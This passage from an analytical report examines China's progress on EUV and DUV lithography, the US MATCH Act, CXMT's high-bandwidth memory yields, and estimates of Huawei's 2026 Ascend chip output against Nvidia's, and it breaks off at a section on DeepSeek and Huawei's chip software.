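| Power at the intermediate focus (watts) | Published wafers per hour | Wafers per hour from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 26 |
| 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 600 | 220 | 220 |
| 1,000 (planned) | 330 | 281 |

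The formula is rough because different coatings and layers need different doses. It gives too low a figure at 1,000 watts, partly because ASML also plans to speed up the rest of the machine. The mask, for example, will have to move faster, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. The article describes the 1,000-watt tests as a research milestone rather than a product.

An EUV machine with a weak light source can still print chips, but slowly. With a 10-watt source, a machine that costs around $250 million would expose about seven wafers an hour, and a single wafer may need several EUV exposures.

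### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not made working chips. It filled nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. Engineers had tried and failed to match ASML's compact design, and made theirs many times larger to get more power.

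The team included Chinese-born engineers and scientists who had recently retired from ASML. They worked under false names, even among former colleagues who recognized them. People close to the project said reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the retirees' knowledge of the machines. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from EUV and DUV machines, with a camera filming each desk. The government ran the project, and Huawei coordinated a network of companies and research institutes involving thousands of engineers.

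Some of the prototype's parts came from older ASML machines, and others came from ASML's suppliers through secondhand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. The prototype also contained export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to two sources. Canon said it was unaware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. The prototype therefore doesn't show that China can make all of the machine's parts.

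The prototype's main weakness was its optics. The team had struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics got the machine working by finding a way to bring EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of refinement.

Much of Reuters' account comes from two anonymous people, though other sources confirmed some details. In *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, an editorial in a Dutch technology magazine, van Gerven (2025) called "prototype" a generous name for a machine that had only emitted light. The objection is fair, since Reuters gave no figures for the machine's power, resolution or overlay.

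No later result has become public. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, from August 2026, says the machine had not yet exposed a wafer and describes two Chinese teams working on light sources. One team, led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, uses a solid-state laser and converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light. Commercial machines need about 5.5%. Solid-state lasers use electricity more efficiently than ASML's carbon dioxide lasers and take up less space, which could eventually be an advantage.

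The other team, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, makes its plasma with an electric discharge that a laser helps to start. Its source has reportedly reached about 100 watts, a sixth of the power of ASML's production sources. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* gives a less favorable assessment of China's discharge source, comparing it to Western technology from 15 years earlier and rating it 20 times less powerful. ASML shipped one machine with a discharge source, to the research institute imec in 2011, before choosing the more complex laser method.

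### Langdao Silex's light source

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup that former members of a Tsinghua University laboratory founded in 2024, showed a prototype EUV light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai in autumn 2026. Visitors didn't see it operating. The company claims more than 15 watts of EUV power, over 100 hours of continuous operation and 90% domestic components, but hasn't explained whether the 90% refers to the number of parts or their value. SMIC's investment arm is among its backers, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026).

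Langdao's 15 watts are not comparable with ASML's figures if the company measured them at the plasma. ASML reports power at the intermediate focus, after much of the light has been lost at the collector. Langdao hasn't said where it measured, but Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* presumes the measurement was at the plasma, because the company has shown no complete collection system.

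Brandt and Farrar, who worked at Cymer, give the numbers for a conversion. Their collector covered 5 steradians, or about 80% of the half-sphere into which engineers usually measure the light. It reflected 50% of what reached it, and 90% of that got to the intermediate focus:

15 watts × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90 ≈ 5.4 watts

Langdao's other specifications also suggest that the measurement was taken at the plasma. A little over 2% of its 1,000-watt laser's power becomes EUV light, or about 20 watts at the plasma. The same collector would deliver only about 7 of those watts.

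At 5.4 watts, the formula above gives fewer than four wafers an hour. ASML introduced 250-watt sources for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. Measured after collection, these were about 46 times as powerful as Langdao's, and the current 600-watt sources are about 110 times as powerful. Dividing 250 by 15 gives a ratio of only 17 because Langdao's 15 watts is measured before collection.

Langdao's staff said commercializing the technology would take three to five years, and that they still had to raise its power and make it run steadily for longer. Tom's Hardware points out that ASML and Cymer took about six years to get from 11 watts to between 125 and 150. A hundred hours is also far short of the industry's early target of 30,000 hours for a source's most critical components. Langdao is also developing a more powerful source but hasn't published its output.

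A weak light source could still be useful for testing light-sensitive coatings, inspecting masks and developing better mirrors. China would need all of these for a complete machine, and so far it lacks most of the supply chain.

### Homemade DUV machines

China is closer to replacing ASML's DUV immersion machines. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making domestic versions. Potkin's Reuters article, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and the first were to go to SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

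Aishengna had brought together engineers from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and Yuliangsheng, a startup with links to Huawei. SMEE announced an immersion machine in 2023 but never got it into use. SMIC had been testing Yuliangsheng's machine since September 2025. The Financial Times compared that machine's design with an ASML model from 2008.

Chinese immersion machines could matter sooner than a Chinese EUV machine because they need far less new technology. Their light comes from a gas laser and passes through air, lenses and a film of water. SMIC already knows how to make 7-nanometer-class chips with immersion machines. The Chinese machine can reportedly print 28-nanometer-class features in one exposure, so SMIC could use it for simpler layers first and keep its ASML machines for the hardest ones.

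CXMT has a similar reason to want a Chinese-made lithography machine. It makes its most advanced memory with multiple patterning on immersion machines, so a shortage of them would limit its growth even if it had enough factory space, according to Tom's Hardware.

Nobody has published the speed or overlay of Aishengna's machine. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nanometers. In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract for a simpler, non-immersion machine with a specified overlay of 15 nanometers, nearly as wide as the 16-nanometer lines that SMIC has to align. Aishengna's machine must have a much smaller overlay than that to help with SMIC's finest layers. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's, and analysts at JP Morgan Chase noted that a handful of machines does not prove reliable mass production.

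Aishengna also depends on Japan for many critical components, and delays at suppliers there limited the 2026 plan to about five machines. The Japanese government could cut off these parts, so assembling the machines in China doesn't yet protect the country from export controls.

Chinese factories will rely mainly on ASML's machines for years. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports an estimate that those factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. They have therefore added at least 170 in about three years, or nearly 60 a year. If Aishengna meets its target for 2027, it will supply about a third of that annual number.

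The existing machines also need ASML's spare parts, software updates and technicians. Chinese factories have been preparing to lose this support by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the gray market, sometimes combining pieces of several older machines. Domestic suppliers accounted for only 18% of Chinese lithography purchases in 2025, mostly for older chips and for packaging, compared with more than 40% of purchases of etching and thin-film equipment.

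### When could a Chinese EUV machine make chips?

The government wants the Shenzhen prototype to produce working chips by 2028. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. In April 2025, before the prototype was public knowledge, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years".

Korean specialists hold views closer to Fouquet's. Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV technology at Hanyang University, told The Korea Herald that China might manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to develop a machine for mass production within a decade. He pointed out that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never made EUV work commercially. In a later article by Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Ahn suggested that China publicizes prototypes partly to persuade the United States to relax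 its controls. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results.

China has an advantage that ASML didn't, because commercial EUV machines already exist. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that the Chinese team therefore isn't starting from zero. He thinks the project is technically feasible and that the only question is how long it will take.

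Ahn and the project's insiders could both be right. A prototype can make a few working chips at a few wafers an hour and at any cost, while a production machine has to run day and night and make chips cheaply. ASML's history gives a rough idea of the time between the two. According to Fomenkov and colleagues, chipmakers were using early machines with 10-watt sources to develop their manufacturing processes by 2011, about five to seven years before production machines were available. If the Shenzhen prototype makes its first chips between 2028 and 2030 and the next stage takes as long, production machines would arrive between 2033 and 2037.

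Chinese engineers might develop an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine faster than ASML did by copying a design that works. They might also take longer, because they have no optics supplier like Zeiss and have to develop the light source, mirrors, masks and coatings at the same time. Either way, the AI chips that Huawei plans to sell through 2030 will almost certainly have to be made with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

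Domestic DUV machines would let SMIC make more chips of the current kind, but they may not let it shrink its chips much further. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their chips any more with the tools they have, though SemiAnalysis's estimates for N+4 suggest there is some room left.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the US House and Senate to close off most of China's remaining access to foreign lithography machines. The bill would ban sales of DUV immersion machines anywhere in China and restrict the servicing of machines at five companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the storage-chip maker YMTC.

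The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt similar rules, which could be extended by up to 90 days. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department could apply American rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. Lawmakers have since weakened the bill, dropping a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool, according to Tom's Hardware. But Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that the bill still included the countrywide restriction on immersion machines.

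The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters hope to attach it to the annual defense bill, which almost always passes, and Congress is due to decide within weeks. The office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, said it expected the bill to be attached (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in November that his government was focused on stopping the bill. Dutch members of parliament then wrote to Congress that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they are supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

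Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that Chinese companies use ASML's machines to make the AI chips that Washington is trying to limit. American toolmakers face stricter rules than their foreign competitors, so companies in allied countries can take the sales that American ones lose, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) quotes an advocacy group that calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain".

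ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would lead China to develop competing machines sooner. ASML has a large financial stake in the restrictions, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and IO+ reports that up to $9 billion could be at risk. Its sales to China also help fund the research that keeps it ahead.

Some evidence supports Dassen's argument. China began aggressively recruiting foreign-based chip experts in 2019, the year the Dutch government blocked an EUV sale. But Yuliangsheng was founded in 2022, before the Netherlands restricted any DUV machines, so China was already working on replacements for machines it could still buy. Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers have had to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, so Aishengna will have customers with or without the MATCH Act.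 The people who told Reuters about the Shenzhen project also said that export controls had slowed China's progress and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips.

The ban on servicing could have a larger and quicker effect than the ban on sales. At 20 machines a year, Aishengna would take 17 years to replace the 340 already in China. If ASML's machines became unreliable within a year or two without its support, SMIC's output of AI chips could fall long before domestic machines could replace them.

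Chinese technicians might be able to keep the machines running, though. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, expects that Aishengna would probably take over the machines, hire ASML's local staff and learn from the machines by taking them apart. In that case the United States would have given Aishengna experienced engineers and working examples to copy.

The bill would also affect non-AI chips. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines. Beijing might retaliate by restricting exports of raw materials. It has also adopted rules under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so China could punish ASML for obeying American law.

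## Huawei's 2026 chip output and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Lithography limits how many logic dies China can make in the long run, but in 2026 Huawei's shortage of memory is worse than its shortage of logic dies. Chinese factories produce very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so Huawei has relied on foreign HBM bought before the US export controls of December 2024, smuggled HBM, and a slower Chinese substitute.

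### How HBM is made and why so much of it fails

A stack of HBM consists of DRAM dies that store the data, a base die that routes signals in and out, and the packaging that binds them together, according to Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (2025). Its speed comes from the width of its connection. A stack of HBM2 has 1,024 data lines that each carry up to 3.2 billion bits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. That is about 410 gigabytes a second in total (1,024 × 3.2 ÷ 8). Huawei's Ascend 910C gets its 3.2 terabytes a second from eight stacks of roughly this speed. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, reportedly began mass-producing HBM2 in 2024, according to the same article.

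The factory first makes the DRAM dies on a wafer, much as it would for ordinary memory. It then etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to make vertical wires, called through-silicon vias. After grinding the wafer down to about 50 micrometers, it cuts out the dies, stacks eight or 12 of them and joins them with tiny solder bumps.

A CXMT HBM chip may contain about 3,000 vias, according to *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), which relays a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun. For 90% of chips to have all 3,000 vias working, at most about one via in 28,000 can fail, unless the design includes spares.

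Stacking causes further losses, because thin dies crack, warp and bond badly, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer survives with probability *p*, a stack of *n* layers survives with probability *p*^*n*. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that 70% of CXMT's eight-layer stacks survive, which works out to 95.6% per layer. At the same rate per layer, 59% of 12-layer stacks and 49% of 16-layer stacks would survive.

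CXMT loses even more dies before stacking than during it. HBM needs larger and faster DRAM dies than a laptop does, and Wang and colleagues estimate that only 35% of CXMT's dies are good enough. Multiplying that by the 70% stacking yield gives an overall yield of about 25%.

Later reports do not show better yields. Chosun put the initial yield of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 at 25 to 30%, with about 70% of those chips passing the final tests, so 18 to 21% are usable. In early December 2026, Hindustan Times also reported that only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3 was usable, though it may have relied on the same information. For the next generation, HBM3E, two people told Reuters that 20 to 30% of CXMT's output works, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). HBM3E should be harder to make than HBM3, so the similar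 figures suggest that the reports count failures at different stages. At a 20% yield, CXMT needs three and a half times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same amount of working memory.

### The foreign stockpiles

Huawei could ship hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2025 because Chinese companies had stocked up on foreign parts. Patel and colleagues estimate that these companies obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung had plenty available because it had struggled to sell its HBM to Western AI chipmakers. The US government announced its export controls on December 2, 2024, but didn't require full compliance until December 31, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates.

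Huawei had also acquired more than 2.9 million Ascend logic dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. It bought the wafers, worth about $500 million, through the intermediary Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Each 910C uses two dies, so the supply was enough for at most 1.45 million chips. The 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory were enough for about 1.6 million.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of that year and the TSMC dies by about June 2026. Epoch AI thinks the memory has lasted longer. Its calculation goes as follows:

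1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks. At 16 gigabytes each, that is 166 million gigabytes.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128, a total of 97 million gigabytes. A fifth of packages failed, so Huawei used up about 122 million.
3. That left 45 million gigabytes, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses.

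Huawei used smuggled memory in some of its 2025 chips, which left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. It could therefore make about 430,000 910Cs in 2026, after which Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will be gone.

The smuggling figure is the weakest part of this calculation. Epoch AI looked at two Samsung distributors whose revenue had jumped, treated the excess revenue as sales of restricted HBM, and converted it to gigabytes by assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. But there is other evidence of smuggling. Wang and colleagues report that intermediaries ship partly assembled modules into China, where companies remove the HBM and put it on Chinese chips.

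### One logic die with two kinds of memory

Huawei designed its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Xu (2025) explained in a Huawei keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, that the chip comes in two versions with the same logic circuitry. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of cheaper memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half as fast as the 910C's. The 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes that delivers 4 terabytes a second.

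Huawei intends the 950PR for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. The 950DT is for training and for decoding, the stage in which the model generates its answer one token at a time. For the model with 70 billion weights in the earlier example, processing a prompt of 4,000 tokens requires 560 trillion operations, or at least 0.56 seconds on either chip. Reading the weights takes only 0.04 seconds on the 950PR and 0.02 on the 950DT, so the 950PR's slower memory hardly matters for prefill. But memory speed limits decoding for a single user to at most 23 tokens a second on the 950PR and 57 on the 950DT.

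Huawei calls the memory in both the 950PR and the 950DT HBM. Epoch AI suspects that the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic to be HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities. Huawei's schedule is also consistent with this. It began mass production of the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT had almost no HBM to sell, and scheduled the 950DT for the end of the year.

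Huawei may be able to build only a lower-memory version of the 950DT in quantity. It also lists a version with 96 gigabytes of memory, which Epoch AI takes to mean four stacks with eight layers each instead of 12. CXMT is more likely to be able to make eight-layer stacks than 12-layer ones.

### Counting Huawei's 2026 chips

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from the number of chips each memory source can supply. The H100e column uses the conversion rates given earlier, 0.505 for a 950 and about 0.77 for a 910C.

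| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 331,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 870,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, one twenty-sixth of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. It expects Nvidia to make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and those chips to be six to seven times as fast on average.

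The number of 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The overall total of 1.5 million matches Huawei's expected shipments, as reported by The Wall Street Journal. Both reports describe what Huawei intends to do, so they can't confirm that it will succeed.

Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it got more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to supply 2 million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000, though the two aren't independent because both use SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers. The forecast of Huawei's total was too low, mainly because it left out chips with slower memory. Patel and colleagues considered such memory unsuitable for large-scale inference, but Huawei found a use for it by making a separate chip for prefill.

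Huawei may be unable to make even 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. If Huawei got no Chinese HBM in 2026, its output would fall by only 14%, and Nvidia's lead would grow from 26-fold to about 30-fold. The effect would be much worse in 2027, when Huawei would have no HBM stockpile left.

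The memory shortage has also made Huawei's chips more expensive. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60% because of component shortages, according to Inc. Russia. If that increase applies to Epoch AI's assumed price, the B300 now also offers more memory bandwidth per dollar. Reuters found that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50%.

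### Why the gap is also given as 200-fold

Epoch AI's estimate of a nearly 200-fold gap counts only the Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM, about 121,000 H100e in the table. It is therefore an estimate of what Huawei could make without the stockpile, smuggling or slower memory, while the 26-fold figure estimates what Huawei will make.

The larger figure is the product of two advantages. Nvidia has far more usable HBM, and it gets more computing power out of each gigabyte:

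| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Arithmetic speed per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Total arithmetic speed (the product of the two) | about 200 | about 100 |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

The memory gap narrows because CXMT is converting production lines to HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that it devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and that this will rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Monthly production will be lower until each of those dates, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Accounting for the gradual increase and the delay reduces Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise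 be.

Meanwhile Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory more than triples, because its chips improve faster and may carry less memory. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's 2028 chip, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 gigabytes. Nvidia originally planned about 1,000, but HBM is scarce for Nvidia too. If it kept to the original plan with the same supply of HBM, it could build only about a quarter as many chips, and its lead over Huawei would be closer to 25-fold than 100-fold. The 2028 forecast therefore depends as much on Nvidia's design choices as on CXMT's progress.

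The 200-fold figure understates China's self-sufficiency because it excludes the 950PR, which probably also uses Chinese memory. Including the 950PR raises the output of chips with Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100e and narrows the gap to 46-fold.

Huawei looks stronger in every case when chips are compared by memory bandwidth, which is the better measure for decoding. Its 1.5 million chips for 2026 together have about as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, so Nvidia is still about 18-fold ahead by this measure.

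### Other estimates of Huawei's output

Other analysts also estimate that Huawei's output will be a few percent of American output. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Feith (2026) cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, while the United States will produce 6.89 million. Huawei's output would be 0.9 to 2.3% of the American total, which Feith rounds to 1 to 2%.

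IFP compares Huawei with all American designers, including Google and Amazon, so its percentage should be lower than Epoch AI's. IFP also seems to expect fewer Huawei chips than Epoch AI does. By the measure used in American export rules, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Ascend chips would equal about 250,000 B300s, well above IFP's range.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire made two forecasts of Huawei's output. In the more generous one, Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but its output would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%. The median forecast was for half as many chips, which would put Huawei's output at under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

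The generous assumption turned out to be right for 2025, since Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both estimate that Huawei made about 800,000 chips. The US Commerce Department had predicted 200,000 Chinese AI chips. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, halfway between McGuire's two forecasts. American officials and analysts have underestimated Huawei's production before, but the top of Epoch AI's range for 2026 is only 6% of Nvidia's output, so Huawei would still be far behind even if that figure were four times too low.

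### CXMT's expansion

CXMT has the money to make more HBM. It earned $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, and listed its shares in Shanghai in July. It runs three DRAM factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and Tom's Hardware reports that plants under construction or planned could raise the total above 600,000. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. Wang and colleagues now expect it to reach 500,000 by the end of 2028.

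CXMT's technology is improving too. In late 2025 Zakaria described the company as an HBM2 maker, more than two generations behind its Korean and American rivals. By October 2026 it had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and was planning limited production before the end of the year, though in tests the samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Samsung was already selling HBM4. Chinese companies can still buy many of the tools for thinning and cutting dies. The United States restricts sales of Lam Research's via-etching machines, but Tokyo Electron of Japan can still sell via-etching machines to Chinese companies.

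However, CXMT has a strong commercial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. A worldwide shortage has raised the price of ordinary DRAM so much that it is more profitable than CXMT's HBM, and Wang and colleagues calculate that a wafer yields over three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM. CXMT's share prospectus doesn't mention HBM at all. Wang and colleagues' forecast of 100,000 wafers a month assumes that the government will push the company to make more HBM anyway.

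The packaging plant that CXMT is building in Shanghai is a more concrete sign of its plans. It should be able to handle about 30,000 units a month, according to Tom's Hardware. If a unit is a wafer, that capacity matches the forecast for the end of 2026. If it is a finished stack, the plant could package enough memory for only about 90,000 950DTs a year.

Smaller memory makers have added little to the HBM supply so far. XMC, a foundry in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line with a planned capacity of 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production. Epoch AI nonetheless assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei.

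### Huawei's faster roadmap

In September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* took this as a sign of growing confidence. The new roadmap makes one well-known forecast look too pessimistic about Huawei. Epoch AI and McGuire both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. That ratio compares Nvidia's Rubin, at 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second in training, with Huawei's 950, at 2 quadrillion. The 960DT will do 4 quadrillion, which cuts the ratio to about nine. The 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, should do 8 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

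The 960DT could make the memory shortage worse. It has twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT but 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the reduced 950DT. Huawei would get a third less computing power from the same supply of HBM by making 960DTs instead of reduced 950DTs. Customers may still prefer the 960DT because large models need the memory.

The 960PR is more promising. Its 192 gigabytes of memory deliver 2.4 terabytes a second, the same bandwidth per gigabyte as the 950PR, so Huawei probably plans to keep using slower memory that CXMT can make in bulk. Epoch AI had seen no sign of this in the earlier roadmap, and its forecast that Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028 covers only chips with Chinese HBM. Huawei plans to make 750,000 units of the 950PR in 2026. If it made as many units of the 960PR in a year, they would add about 760,000 H100 equivalents.

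Huawei admits that it can't meet demand at home. Its deputy chairman, Eric Xu, said that AI chips, optical modules and memory were all in very short supply and that Huawei could send only small test quantities abroad, according to United Daily News.

### A larger market share without a smaller gap

Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren, MetaX and Alibaba's T-Head also design and sell AI chips, and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, plans to launch five chips by 2030, according to KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer*. TrendForce reports that ByteDance has discussed buying inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX. The Chinese government plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centers over five years, with at least 80% of the core technology coming from Chinese companies, according to Fortune (2026).

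These companies partly compete with Huawei for the same memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. If the other designers got as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, all Chinese chips with Chinese HBM would total about 1.5 million H100e in 2028, compared with 1 million for Huawei alone and nearly 100 million for Nvidia.

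Financial analysts expect Chinese chipmakers to dominate their home market. Hindustan Times reports a UBS forecast that they could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. According to *How far is China from becoming self-sufficient in AI?*, UBS had previously expected them to reach 90% in 2029. Morgan Stanley forecasts 86% by 2030.

These forecasts can all be right even if China falls further behind the United States, because market share doesn't measure the size of the market. China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, and the domestic share rises when Chinese companies buy fewer foreign chips.

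Suppose China obtains 100 units of new computing power in 2026, 50 from Chinese designers and 50 from imports. By 2028, the Chinese designers quadruple their output to 200 units, and imports fall to 22. The domestic share rises from 50% to 90%, but the total grows only 2.2-fold. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow more than fourfold over the same two years, so the ratio of Nvidia's output to China's supply would nearly double.

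Prices also distort market shares measured by revenue. When Huawei charges 60% more for a chip, that raises its revenue without increasing China's computing power. UBS expected Chinese companies' revenue growth to come "at the expense of compromising performance".

A large home market could still help China, though mostly after 2028. It gives Huawei and CXMT steady customers, money for new factories and practice at making difficult products.

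### Could Huawei catch up by 2030?

Epoch AI tested an optimistic scenario in which Chinese factories process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. Some analysts expect China to reach only 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month.

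Huawei would still make 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Even if Nvidia's output didn't grow for two years, it would be about seven times Huawei's.

The calculation depends on the Ascend 980, a chip that Huawei had not yet described when Epoch AI made its estimate. Epoch AI guessed that it would do 16 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. Huawei has since announced 28 quadrillion, so for developers who can use 4-bit arithmetic, the chip is much better than Epoch AI assumed. The estimate in H100e doesn't rise, though, because it depends on 8-bit speed. If Epoch AI assumed that the chip would be half as fast at 8 bits as at 4, like the 950, it expected 8 quadrillion operations a second, and Huawei's preliminary figure is 7.2 quadrillion.

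Smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, an amount Epoch AI considers implausible.

The 2030 scenario also assumes that SMIC can make all the logic dies and that Chinese companies can package them. If everything went well, Huawei would produce between half and four fifths as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia is producing in 2026.

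## DeepSeek and the software for Huawei's chips

Estimates of Huawei's output in H100e are based on the speeds in its chips' specifications. The chips' actual speeds depend largely on software. Nvidia has been building its software platform, CUDA, since the mid-2000s, while Huawei first released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek's experience is the best-documented case of a Chinese developer trying to move from Nvidia's platform to Huawei's. DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025, but by December 2026 it was using them to serve large numbers of users.

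### From a line of code to a chip

Developers describe a model in a framework, usually PyTorch, as a series of operations on tables of numbers called matrices. The most common heavy operation is multiplying two matrices, which takes one line of PyTorch. Several layers of software turn that line into work for a chip:

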